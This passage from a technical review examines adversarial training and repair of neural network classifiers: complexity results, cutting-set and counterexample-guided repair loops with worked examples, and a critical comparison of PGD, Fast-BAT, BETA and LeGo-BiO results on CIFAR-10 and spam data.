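Exact fitting with real-valued weights is probably harder still. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) studies networks with one hidden ReLU layer, two inputs and two outputs. It shows that deciding whether such a network can fit given data is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial with integer coefficients has a real root. Some data sets of whole numbers can be fitted only with irrational weights. With a single output, the problem is NP-complete.

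The adversary-correction problem tolerates rounding better, because the correct class only has to lead by δ, not reach an exact score. If the lead exceeds δ by some margin, slightly rounding the weights does no harm. Bertschinger and colleagues think that approximate training might be in NP for a similar reason, but know of no proof.

There is also an easy case, in which the network has more hidden units than there are data points and no two identical inputs have different labels. Weights that fit the data then always exist, so a network with a hundred hidden units can fit 50 adversarial points. But these weights may be far from the original ones and may ruin the network's performance on the other 60,000 training images, which the correction problem is meant to prevent.

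For a linear classifier, the smallest correction is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Hardness proofs use networks constructed for the proof, and Marro and Lombardi say they do not consider how likely their networks are to arise in practice. They still offer the gap between the two classes as a reasonable explanation for why attackers keep breaking new defenses. They point out that logic puzzles of the "there exists, for all" kind are much harder in practice than those with only "there exists".

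Worst-case hardness is at best a suggestive explanation for why people struggle to fit robust networks. It can't explain the difficulty by itself, because ordinary training is also NP-hard, yet gradient descent routinely fits networks with millions of units to clean data.

Marro and Lombardi's own experiments show that typical cases can be much easier than the worst case. They ran seven heuristic attacks, including PGD and random noise, on about 2,250 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and compared the nearest adversarial point any attack found with the true nearest one from an exact solver. The heuristic distance was on average 4.1% too large on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10, where the error was below one brightness step for 98% of images. The full comparison took about 45,000 core-hours, whereas a faster version of the heuristic attacks did almost as well in about eight hours on a desktop.

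These networks were small, with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 ones classified at most 56% of clean images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also had to leave out the images on which the exact solver did not reach an optimum, about 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. Heuristics may well do worst on those images. As with any failed attack, the heuristics' errors all make the network look more robust than it is.

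The paper also proposes a defense that doesn't require robust training. Counter-Attack runs an exact attack on every input and rejects the input if it finds a point within ε that has a different label. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε to a misclassified point x′. Then x is within ε of x′ and has a different label, so Counter-Attack rejects x′. Running this defense is NP-hard, and fooling it with a larger perturbation is Σ2^P-complete, so here attacking is harder than defending. But the network itself is no more robust than before, so if most inputs have an adversarial point within ε, Counter-Attack rejects most inputs, including harmless ones.

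### The cutting-set loop

Robust optimization has a standard way of using finite lists when the full set of constraints is infinite:

1. Find the best solution that satisfies the constraints at the listed points.
2. Search the full set for a point where this solution violates its constraint.
3. If there is none, stop. Otherwise add the point to the list and return to step 1.

Mutapcic and Boyd (2009) describe this loop for convex problems in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*. An earlier version by Blankenship and Falk dates from 1976. If the search in step 2 always finds the worst point, the method converges to the optimum of the full problem. If the search is approximate, the method may not reach that optimum, and its final solution may violate some constraints.

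Their numerical results are encouraging. The loop typically needed about ten rounds. Because each solution started from the previous one, all the optimization steps together took only three or four times as long as solving the problem once without any robustness requirement. This excludes the time spent searching for violated points, which is the NP-hard part for a deep network.

A small example of the loop uses a linear classifier without a constant, one input x = (0.1, 1) with label +1, and ε = 0.2. The starting weights, (3, −0.1), classify x correctly with a score of 0.2. The task is to find the smallest weight change that gives every point in the ball a score of at least 0.1. The lowest score is at one of the ball's four corners.

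In the first round the worst corner is (−0.1, 1.2), where the score is −0.42. The smallest change that raises the score at a point a from s to 0.1 adds a multiple of a to the weights:

w = ŵ + ((0.1 − s)/‖a‖₂²) a.

Here the multiple is 0.52/1.45 = 0.359, and the new weights are about (2.96, 0.33). With these weights, the classifier fails at a different corner, (−0.1, 0.8), where the score is −0.03. The second round requires a score of at least 0.1 at both corners, and the solution is about (2.93, 0.49). No corner now has a score below 0.1, so the classifier is robust and the loop stops.

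| Corner | Score with (3, −0.1) | Score with (2.96, 0.33) | Score with (2.93, 0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 1.2) | −0.42 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| (−0.1, 0.8) | −0.38 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| (0.3, 0.8) | 0.82 | 1.15 | 1.27 |
| (0.3, 1.2) | 0.78 | 1.29 | 1.47 |
| Squared weight change | 0 | 0.186 | 0.354 |

The loop finished without listing the other two corners, and it needed only one of the corners it did list. At the final weights, the first listed corner has a score of 0.30, well above the requirement, so removing it would change nothing. A search that had returned (−0.1, 0.8) first would have finished in one round, although that corner was not the worst at the time.

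### Lower bounds from finite lists

The squared weight change in the table never decreases, because each new point can only rule out weights. Every figure in the row is also a lower bound on the optimum of the full problem. Weights that satisfy the constraint throughout the ball also satisfy it at the listed points, so the best solution for the list is at least as close to ŵ as the best robust one. After one round, we know that no robust weights have a squared change below 0.186. If the solution for the list is robust, it is the optimum of the full problem.

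For convex problems, Mutapcic and Boyd also give an upper bound. It requires one solution that satisfies every constraint with some margin, even if that solution is far from optimal. In the example, (3, 1) qualifies because its lowest score in the ball is 0.5, though its squared change is 1.21. Mixing about 25% of these weights with 75% of the first-round weights gives (2.97, 0.50), which has a lowest score of exactly 0.1 and a squared change of 0.357. After one round, then, the optimal squared change is between 0.186 and 0.357, and the mixed weights are already robust and nearly optimal.

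None of this carries over automatically to deep networks. Mixing the weights of two networks can produce a third that is worse than either, so the upper bound no longer holds. The lower bound holds only if the finite problem is solved to its global optimum, and training usually finds a local optimum at best.

Suppose there is a single weight w, starting at 0, and the listed points permit only w ≤ −1 or w ≥ 3. The best solution is w = −1, with a squared change of 1. An optimizer that searches among positive weights stops at w = 3, where no small permitted move reduces the change, and reports a squared change of 9. If the full problem requires w ≤ −2 or w ≥ 3, its optimum is w = −2, with a squared change of 4. The reported 9 is larger than 4, so it is not a lower bound on the full problem's optimal value.

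The optimum of Zhao and Kronqvist's finite problem bounds that of their full problem (1) only if the full problem also includes the required margin and the limit on the training loss.

### When does the loop stop?

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) studies the same loop under the name counterexample-guided repair. When a network violates a specification such as ε-robustness, a verifier finds a violating input, called a counterexample, and an optimizer removes the violation. These two steps alternate. If the loop stops, the result is a minimizer of the full repair problem, but only a local one if the optimizer found only a local minimizer. In the single-weight example, if the loop had reached 3 and 3 had passed the check, it would have been a local solution of the full problem but not the best one.

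The loop provably stops in two cases. In the first, the constraint is linear in the input and the inputs form a closed region with flat sides. This covers linear regression, linear support vector machines and networks whose layers are all linear. In the second, the inputs form a box, and the constraint either only rises or only falls as each input coordinate increases with the others fixed. This covers linear classifiers and single ReLU or sigmoid units. Both proofs use the fact that there is always a worst point at a corner. Since there are finitely many corners and the loop never adds the same one twice, it must stop.

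A deep network's worst point can be anywhere in the ball, and it moves when the weights change. Boetius and colleagues couldn't settle whether the loop always stops in this case, which is the one that matters for robust image classifiers. They did find an example with unbounded inputs where the loop never stops. In a simplified version, the network outputs max(0, w − x), which must be at least 1. Whatever w is, some larger x violates this, so the loop keeps raising w and finding a larger x without end. Their full example has a second adjustable weight that could solve the problem at once, but nothing in the objective makes the optimizer use it. Perturbation balls are bounded, so x can't keep growing in this way there.

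The loop can also run forever if the verifier returns any counterexample rather than the worst one. Suppose the network computes w − x for x between 0 and 1, and we want the smallest |w| that keeps the output at least 0 for every x. The worst input is x = 1, and correcting it gives w = 1, which solves the problem. But if the verifier returns 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2, each correction raises w only to the latest point. The weight never exceeds 1/2, so the inputs above 1/2 are never corrected.

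This failure depends on correcting each point without a margin. If each correction must leave an output of at least 0.1, while the verifier still reports only points with negative outputs, each new counterexample exceeds the last by more than 0.1, so there can be at most ten.

The same argument works for a deep network with bounded weights. A new adversarial point must lie outside the safe boxes of the previous section, at least δ/(2L) from every listed point. A ball can contain only finitely many points at that spacing, so the loop stops with either a network that has no adversarial points in the balls or a finite problem that has no solution. The verifier can return any adversarial point, as long as it finds one whenever one exists. This doesn't contradict Boetius and colleagues, because their loop uses the same threshold for correcting and for checking. For digital images, the loop stops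 even without a required margin, because there are only finitely many of them.

Both arguments allow as many rounds as the astronomical counts in the previous section. Marro and Lombardi's theorem suggests that any useful bound on the number of rounds will have to assume something about the networks. At fixed precision, each round only requires solving NP problems. If a polynomial number of rounds were always enough, a machine that solved NP problems instantly could solve a Σ2^P-complete problem in polynomial time, which researchers believe is impossible.

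Related work on control systems reports a similar gap between theory and practice. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) keeps every counterexample found and notes that the loop is not guaranteed to stop in general, though it has worked well for deep networks. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) guarantees termination for a restricted class of controllers whose decisions depend on a simplified version of the system's state, but finds that the search requires a lot of computation over long horizons.

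### Exact verifiers against quick attacks

Boetius and colleagues tested whether the choice of counterexample matters in practice. They repaired an MNIST classifier (50 cases), ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks (34 cases) and some smaller networks. They used two versions of the same verifier, one that searched until it had the worst counterexample and one that stopped at the first it found.

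The version that stopped early was usually faster on the MNIST and ACAS Xu networks. It tended to need more rounds, but each round took much less time. On the smaller networks the difference was rarely more than 30 seconds. The endless sequence of unhelpful counterexamples never caused a problem in practice.

For the MNIST network, they then ran a PGD attack first and called the verifier only when the attack found no more violations. This made repair considerably faster. The attack took about a tenth of the verifier's time and sometimes found worse violations than the verifier that stopped early. But the verifier often found counterexamples that the attack had missed, so repair had to continue for several more rounds. Using an attack alone therefore risks leaving violations in the network.

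When there are few corners, it is better to list them all from the start than to add them in a loop. Boetius and colleagues also repaired linear regression models with one input, for which two endpoints determine whether a requirement holds over a whole interval. Listing both endpoints gives a problem that a standard solver can solve exactly. Under the stricter of two error limits, this method repaired 72% of the models, while two existing repair loops repaired 58% and 30%. The exact method succeeds whenever a repair exists, so the other 28% could not be repaired under that limit, and the better loop missed about a fifth of the repairable models.

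### Adversarial training as a loop that forgets

Ordinary adversarial training has the same two parts but simplifies both. It replaces the full solution in step 1 with a single gradient step on a batch of images, and it discards adversarial points after using them.

If every round adds one point for each of MNIST's 60,000 training images, the list reaches 600,000 points after ten rounds. *First-order algorithms for robust optimization problems via convex-concave saddle-point Lagrangian reformulation* (2021) says that methods that keep adding constraints can produce excessively large problems, and *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016) says that solving each enlarged problem in full can be prohibitively slow. Both papers favor updating the solution and the worst case together, in steps that require little computation. For convex problems, methods of this kind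 can satisfy the constraints to within a tolerance τ after a number of steps proportional to 1/τ².

Discarding points after correcting them is often harmless because the weights retain the effect of the corrections. In the linear example, suppose we discard (−0.1, 1.2) after the first round and then make the smallest change to the weights that corrects (−0.1, 0.8). The weights become (2.94, 0.49), which are also robust. Their squared distance from the original weights is 0.3548, compared with 0.3545 for the optimum.

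Discarding earlier points does harm when corrections undo one another. In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, correcting t = 1 moves w just above 0.1, which leaves t = −1 violated. Correcting t = −1 then moves w just below −0.1, which leaves t = 1 violated again. A loop that discards earlier points alternates between these two corrections forever. If it kept both points, the second round would show that no weight satisfies them. Adversarial training also provides no lower bound, since it never solves a finite problem over all the points found so far.

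### A method that tracks one worst point

*Semi-Infinite Nonconvex Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Melcher, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm with convergence guarantees that also avoids a growing list of points. It minimizes a worst-case objective subject to infinitely many constraints, and neither the objective nor the constraints have to be convex in the weights. For instance, it could minimize the worst-case loss on one task while keeping the worst-case loss on another below a limit.

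The algorithm keeps one approximate worst point for the objective and one for the constraints. Let p and q be the gradients of the objective and the constraint with respect to the weights at these points. While the constraint is violated, the weights move in the direction

d = −p − λq, with λ = max(0, (α‖q‖₂ − p·q)/‖q‖₂²),

where α is a small positive number. This is the direction closest to −p that also reduces the violation at a set rate. Suppose p = (1, 0), q = (−1, 1) and α = 0.1. Following −p alone would increase the violation. The formula gives λ = 0.57 and d = (−0.43, −0.57), which lowers both the objective and the violation. If the constraint is satisfied, λ is zero and the step is ordinary gradient descent. A few steps of gradient ascent then update the two worst points.

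The guarantee concerns three quantities: how far the weights are from a stationary point, where no small permitted move improves the objective; how badly they violate the constraints; and how far the multiplier λ is from being zero whenever a constraint has slack. To bring these below a tolerance τ, the algorithm needs a number of iterations proportional to

τ^(−3), τ^(−6θ) and τ^(−3θ/(1−θ)),

respectively. The exponent θ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the gradient of the squared violation fades as the violation shrinks. At θ = 1/2 all three are τ^(−3), so a tolerance ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many iterations. At θ = 0.9 the last becomes τ^(−27), which is no practical guarantee at all.

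The theorem's assumptions are also demanding. For fixed weights, the function that the attacker maximizes must either be strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere and has a single peak, or satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which gradient ascent still reaches the maximum. In the second case, perturbations must also be unbounded. The linear example meets neither set of requirements, because its score has no curvature and its perturbations lie in a box. A deep network's loss isn't generally concave in the pixels either.

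A further assumption is that the gradient of the constraint with respect to the weights vanishes only where the constraint is satisfied. This rules out points where an algorithm can get stuck while violating the constraint, which are what make non-convex constraints difficult. Melcher and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail for ReLU networks and recommend smooth activation functions, for which they say it holds. But it can fail for smooth activation functions too. For example, if a network has tanh units, all its weights and constants are zero, and there are equally many examples of each of K classes, then its average cross-entropy is log K and the gradient is zero. If the limit on the loss is below log K, the constraint is violated and the algorithm has no direction in which to repair it. The theorem that Melcher and colleagues rely on describes a function near each of its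 stationary points, but doesn't guarantee that the constraint is satisfied there.

In the experiments, the new algorithm did better than a loop that adds the most violated constraints. It reduced all three quantities on a data set of paired MNIST digits and on a medical one, while the loop failed to satisfy the constraints. However, these results are weak evidence about adversarial examples, because the adversary chose how much weight to give each training example and did not change the pixels. An added penalty also made the adversary's problem strongly concave. The loop used an approximate gradient-based solver for each finite problem, so it may have failed because of the solver rather than the growing list of constraints.

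## Experiments with the attacker inside training

None of the guarantees in the previous section covers PGD training of a deep network, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Mądry and colleagues introduced the method in 2017, and five years later Zhang and colleagues still counted it among the most powerful defenses. The main complaint was that it was slow. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 project that used 128 GPUs for adversarial training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs much larger than CIFAR-10.

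Researchers still use PGD training as the baseline on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten-step PGD attacks. It classified 83.71% of clean test images correctly, but 43.64% under the most damaging of five attacks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also used ten-step PGD, on the very similar PreActResNet-18, and reports 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack.

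The same recipe on nearly the same network gave results 3.3 points apart, and the true difference is probably larger, because AutoAttack would most likely have lowered the first figure. Most of the improvements described below are about this size or smaller, so they are meaningful only when one team trained both networks under the same conditions, and even then they may not be.

### The best score and the resources behind it

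*Auto-ART* (2026) gives 70.69% as the state of the art at ε = 8/255, but it tests only ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard, so the leaderboard's record may well be higher. The 70.69% model comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang and colleagues, 2023), and its training used images generated by a diffusion model.

The network is a WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers, each 16 times the basic width. Calculating from the architecture gives about 267 million weights, 24 times as many as PreActResNet-18. It needs about 39 billion multiplications per image, compared with 0.56 billion for the smaller network. Every attack step and weight update therefore takes about 70 times as much computation, before counting any extra training images.

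Robey and colleagues list AutoAttack results for nine leading models from 2021 to 2023, including a smaller one by Wang and colleagues with about 36 million weights. It scored 67.31%, and a network seven times larger scored 3.4 points higher. Two other models come from a single 2021 paper and share the WideResNet-70-16 architecture, yet they scored 66.58% and 64.25%. Something besides size evidently affects the score, but the list doesn't include training data or running times, so it can't be used to work out how much each factor contributes.

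Even the smaller model by Wang and colleagues scores 20 points higher than the PGD-trained PreActResNet-18, a far larger gain than any change of formulation in this section produces.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same architecture. Where the architectures matched directly, the robust models were 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on clean images. A method that gains two points of robust accuracy and loses two points of clean accuracy may therefore have only traded one for the other.

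### Fast-BAT compared with one-step and two-step training

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues compared Fast-BAT, which adds the attacker's response to the weight update, with three baselines on CIFAR-10:

- Fast-AT, the one-step method.
- Fast-AT with gradient alignment, a penalty that encourages the loss to have similar gradients at nearby inputs.
- PGD-2, which is PGD training with two attack steps.

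Each run trained a PreActResNet-18 for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) on a single RTX 3090 graphics card and kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy. The table gives averages over ten runs, in percent. Each network was tested with the same ε used in its training.

| Method | Clean, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 | Seconds per epoch |
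|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 82.39 | 41.87 | 44.15 | 12.49 | 23.1 |
| Fast-AT with gradient alignment | 79.71 | 43.24 | 58.29 | 17.97 | 75.3 |
| PGD-2 | 81.97 | 41.73 | 68.04 | 15.40 | about 35 (estimate) |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97 | 45.19 | 68.16 | 18.79 | 61.4 |

Fast-BAT has the highest robust accuracy at both perturbation sizes. The fairest comparison is with PGD-2, because both methods compute two attack gradients per update. At 8/255, Fast-BAT gains 3.5 points under AutoAttack but loses 2.0 on clean images. At 16/255, it gains 3.4 points and loses nothing on clean images, so a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy can't explain that gain.

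Extra computation might explain Fast-BAT's lead. Fast-AT makes two gradient passes per update, and each adds about 11.6 seconds to an epoch. The table's estimate for PGD-2 assumes three passes at that speed. Fast-BAT's 61.4 seconds per epoch is enough time for slightly more than five passes, and PGD training with four attack steps needs five. The main comparison doesn't include four-step PGD, so it doesn't show how much of Fast-BAT's lead would remain at equal running time.

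Ten-step PGD gives a rough upper reference for Fast-BAT, though comparisons between papers need caution. On the same architecture, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports 46.95% for ten-step PGD at 8/255 and 22.29% at 16/255, which are 1.8 and 3.5 points above Fast-BAT. At Zhang and colleagues' speed, the 11 passes of ten-step PGD would take about 127 seconds per epoch. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, the two methods are nearly equal, with 23.97% and 11.32% for Fast-BAT and 23.78% and 10.93% for ten-step PGD. Fast-BAT therefore seems to achieve most of the robustness of ten-step PGD in about half the time, which is useful even if the bilevel gradient is not the reason.

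There are other reasons to doubt that it is. As shown earlier, Fast-BAT's extra term amounts to a small penalty on the slope of the loss, and its attack step omits the sign operation. The comparison with PGD-2 changes both the extra term and the attack step at once.

Baseline results also vary. *Auto-ART* lists the leaderboard's Fast-AT model at 43.21%, 1.3 points above the average that Zhang and colleagues obtained for the same method. Fast-BAT's lead is 2.0 points over the leaderboard model, compared with 3.3 points over Zhang and colleagues' average.

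A larger network helped Fast-BAT only slightly. Under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, Fast-BAT scored 48.83% with PreActResNet-18 and 49.18% with the 50-layer version. PGD-2 scored 44.62% and 46.17% on the same two networks, so Fast-BAT's lead fell from 4.2 points to 3.0 with the larger one.

### Catastrophic overfitting

At 16/255, Fast-AT classified only 44% of clean images correctly, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points between runs. The cause is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks while still resisting the one-step attack.

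In Robey and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on FGSM correctly classified 94.22% of images attacked with FGSM at the end of training, but only 1.49% of those attacked with ten-step PGD. APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack, reduced its accuracy to zero.

The network classified 75.43% of clean images correctly and did better on FGSM images. This is possible because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. A network can then learn to recognize the perturbation instead of resisting it.

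A one-step attack can also miss an error by stepping past it. In an earlier example, the margin on the interval from −1 to 1 was |t − 0.5| − 0.1, with the clean input at t = 0. The margin initially falls as t increases, so FGSM jumps to t = 1, where the margin is 0.4 and the network is correct. PGD with a step of 0.25 reaches t = 0.5, a misclassified point, in two steps. A defender who trains only on FGSM's point finds no error to correct, and the loss at that point can keep falling while the margin at t = 0.5 becomes more negative.

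When Zhang and colleagues trained without early stopping, Fast-AT's accuracy under PGD dropped sharply once ε exceeded 8/255. Keeping the best checkpoint from before the collapse reduced the damage, but Fast-AT still came last. PGD-2 avoided the collapse, contrary to an earlier finding by Andriushchenko and Flammarion. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to their random starting points, which the earlier implementation of PGD-2 lacked. Fast-BAT also avoided it, which makes sense if it penalizes steep slopes in the loss.

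At large enough perturbations, some one-step methods fail entirely. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports 0.00% accuracy for N-FGSM on CIFAR-100 at ε = 32/255. A version with a safeguard against catastrophic overfitting scored 3.46%, and ten-step PGD scored 4.13%. Random guessing would score 1%, so even the better methods are not much use at this ε.

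The problem still affects fast training on CIFAR-10 at the usual ε. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half its runs. With a guard against the collapse, all four runs survived and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on ResNet-18. Four runs is a small sample, since an unguarded method that fails half the time would survive all four about 6% of the time. Runs in which the guard had to intervene would be more convincing evidence. On healthy runs, its warning statistic never came near the threshold.

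The 50.45% is 5.3 points above Fast-BAT, but it comes from runs of 100 epochs, compared with 20 for Fast-BAT. The paper also takes its baseline scores from an existing benchmark instead of retraining the competing methods. Its method leads two other fast methods by less than half a point, and a multi-step method still scores higher with several times the computation.

### BETA's accuracy and cost

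Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against BETA, their margin-maximizing attack, at ε = 8/255. They compared this method with FGSM and PGD training and with TRADES and MART, two variants of PGD training that change the defender's loss.

They evaluated two checkpoints from each run, the one that did best on a validation set and the last one. The five test attacks were FGSM, PGD with 10 and 40 steps, BETA with 10 steps, and APGD. A network's true robustness can't exceed its accuracy under any of these attacks, so the table gives the lowest of the five results, in percent. The number after each method's name is its number of attack steps, and the number of passes is calculated from the formulas given earlier.

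| Training method | Gradient passes per update | Clean, best checkpoint | Lowest robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Lowest robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 83.71 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 46 | 87.02 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 91 | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 181 | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA beats ten-step PGD by 0.7 percentage points on attacked images and 1.7 on clean ones, but it uses about eight times as many gradient passes. MART's accuracy on attacked images is 44.81%, slightly higher than ten-step BETA's, but its clean accuracy is only 78.80%. Five-step BETA is less robust than PGD despite using four times as many passes, but it is more accurate on clean images, so the two may be at different points on the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

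BETA's computation grows with the number of classes because it runs a separate search for each wrong class. With ten attack steps, an update takes 91 passes for ten classes, 991 for a hundred and 9,991 for a thousand, whereas PGD always takes 11. Running the searches in parallel would save time but not computation. Searching only the few wrong classes with the highest scores would reduce computation, but even perfect searches could then miss an error in a class left out, so the guarantee that motivated BETA would no longer hold. Robey and colleagues tested only the ten-class case.

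### Does BETA eliminate robust overfitting?

Robust overfitting develops more slowly than catastrophic overfitting and also affects training on multi-step attacks. Robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the learning rate is first reduced, then declines. In Robey and colleagues' PGD run, the learning rate first fell at epoch 100, and by the last checkpoint accuracy under 40-step PGD had dropped from 45.91% to 39.45%.

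BETA declined much less. Under the same attack, the ten-step version went from 45.22% to 45.00% and the 20-step version from 49.20% to 48.70%. The five-step version declined the most, by 1.4 points. "Eliminated" is a little strong, but the last checkpoint of a BETA run is almost as good as the best one.

The size of the effect depends on the attack. Under APGD, the PGD-trained network fell by only 1.7 points, to 42.62%. That figure must overstate its robustness by at least 3.2 points, because plain 40-step PGD lowered the same network's accuracy to 39.45%. APGD is usually the stronger attack, so this result is odd, and it is why the table above uses the lowest score.

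BETA changes the attacker's objective but also searches far more thoroughly than PGD, so Robey and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that robust overfitting comes from training on the wrong objective. The experiment lacks a control that uses the same 91 passes with the old objective. Restarting ten-step PGD nine times and keeping the point with the highest loss would provide one. If that run also stopped overfitting, the extra search would be the likely cause.

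The theoretical argument for the claim also does not explain robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images gets worse as training goes on. The argument is that a loss-maximizing attacker can overlook errors around the training images. This explains why a network might end up less robust on those images than the loss suggests, but not why its results on new images should get worse.

Robey and colleagues mention a related result by Mianjy and Arora (2024), who gave the attacker a "reflected" cross-entropy for two-class problems and also found better robustness. But with two classes, a perfect attacker gains nothing by switching to another loss that also rises as the margin falls, so any improvement in robustness would have to come from how gradient steps behave on the new loss.

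BETA has stronger support as a test of trained networks. With 30 steps and no restarts, it came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on all nine leading models and ran about five times as fast on average. But with the same number of steps, APGD-T, the targeted attack already included in AutoAttack, found at least as many errors as BETA on all nine models, so the results support attacking one wrong class at a time rather than BETA in particular.

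### Pessimistic training on emails and reviews

Benfield and colleagues tested their pessimistic bilevel model on text, where the adversaries were real spammers and fake reviewers. They used 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2006 and about 3.2 million Amazon reviews of phones and accessories. For each dataset, they trained on the earliest 2,000 messages and tested on later ones, year by year. The experiment therefore measures how well a filter handles changes over time. It includes no attack algorithm and no perturbation ball, so its results aren't comparable with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

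The score is P4, which combines a classifier's performance on both classes:

P4 = 4·TP·TN / (4·TP·TN + (TP + TN)(FP + FN)),

where TP and TN count the spam and legitimate messages that the filter classifies correctly, and FP and FN count the errors. A perfect filter scores 1. A filter that calls everything spam scores 0, since TN is then zero, whereas the more common F1 score can make such a filter look good when most messages are spam.

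Benfield and colleagues compared their model with ordinary logistic regression, an earlier bilevel model without the similarity limit, and Brückner and Scheffer's older model from 2011. Their model and the one without the limit both beat logistic regression in every test year on both data sets. Brückner and Scheffer's model did worse than those two on emails, except in 2006, and struggled to beat logistic regression on reviews.

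These comparisons give the new model an advantage, because Benfield and colleagues tried 12 combinations of its settings and plotted the best classifier for each year. They made no such selection for logistic regression. Someone running a filter can't select settings this way, because they don't yet have next year's spam.

A further experiment with 100 random starting points suggests that the typical effect is small. Benfield and colleagues treated the yearly differences between the model's median scores and those of logistic regression as a single vector. Its length was between 0.014 and 0.020 for the three similarity thresholds, so no yearly median differed by more than about 0.02. The loosest threshold, 0.9, consistently gave the worst median, which fits the idea that an attacker with too much freedom produces unrealistic messages.

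The clearest benefit was that the model with a similarity limit varied much less across the 100 starting points than the one without, so it needed fewer attempts to find a good filter. This is evidence for restricting the attacker, but it is little evidence for or against pessimistic tie-breaking because, as shown earlier, ties don't affect the defender's loss in this application.

### LeGo-BiO without a PGD control

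Qiu and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with LeGo-BiO, which estimates the attacker's response from changes in the perturbations that an attack returns. They used ε = 10/255 in both training and testing, and the only test attack was 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The results, in percent, were:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LeGo-BiO | 77.18 | 39.08 |
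| Fast-BAT | 76.04 | 39.84 |
| Fast-AT with gradient alignment | 71.40 | 36.44 |
| Fast-AT | 73.34 | 32.56 |

LeGo-BiO roughly matches Fast-BAT and beats Fast-AT by 6.5 points, which Qiu and colleagues take as support for the bilevel approach. But LeGo-BiO used a cyclic learning rate, which rises and then falls during training, while the baselines used a constant one. Zhang and colleagues had used a cyclic rate for all their methods, and they list it among the techniques that Fast-AT's success depends on.

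The baselines do look weak. Linear interpolation between Zhang and colleagues' results under the same attack at 8/255 and 16/255 gives about 39.6% for Fast-AT at 10/255, 42.0% with gradient alignment and 43.5% for Fast-BAT. These estimates are rough because the real curve may not be straight. But all three are higher than LeGo-BiO's 39.08%, and Qiu and colleagues' baselines scored 3.7 to 7.0 points below them.

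The most useful baseline would have been ordinary PGD training with the same attack and learning-rate schedule, because it would differ from LeGo-BiO only by omitting the estimated response. Danskin's theorem predicts that an exact version of that term would contribute nothing here. If ordinary PGD training matched LeGo-BiO's score, the millions of additional attacks in a full sweep would not have improved robustness.

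## Experiments with a fixed set of adversarial points

Zhao and Kronqvist tested the adversary-correction problem on three small image networks, correcting each on a list of 10 to 50 adversarial points. The corrected networks resisted attacks on new images much better than the originals, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But the experiments include no PGD-trained network for comparison, and the attack on CIFAR-10 was weak. Two other teams have since directly compared fixed and regenerated adversarial points in other kinds of classifiers. In both studies, classifiers trained on every point of a fixed list were less robust than undefended ones.

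### Linear cuts for the same points

The constraints of the correction problem are nonlinear in the weights, and two of the three networks have more than 160,000 weights. Zhao and Kronqvist therefore replace each constraint with a linear approximation, called a cut. For a listed point x̃ with correct class y and a rival class j, the cut at the trained weights ŵ is

f_y(x̃; ŵ) − f_j(x̃; ŵ) + (w − ŵ) · ∇_w[f_y(x̃; ŵ) − f_j(x̃; ŵ)] ≥ δ.

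The first two terms give the correct class's current lead, and the third estimates how a weight change would alter it. The limit on the training loss becomes (w − ŵ) · ∇_w ℓ(ŵ) ≤ 0. Minimizing the squared weight change under these linear constraints is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve. Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Solve the quadratic program to get new weights w⁽ᵏ⁾.
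2. Form ten candidates αw⁽ᵏ⁾ + (1 − α)ŵ, with α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, because the full step is often too long.
3. Compute each candidate's training loss and its total violation, which adds up how far the correct class trails its strongest rival at each misclassified listed point.
4. Linearize all the constraints again at w⁽ᵏ⁾ and add the new cuts to the quadratic program.

Twenty rounds produce 200 candidates. The algorithm keeps those that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other candidate is at least as good on both loss and violation and better on one. It then scales both quantities to lie between 0 and 1 and picks the candidate with the lowest value of

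ω × loss + (1 − ω) × violation.

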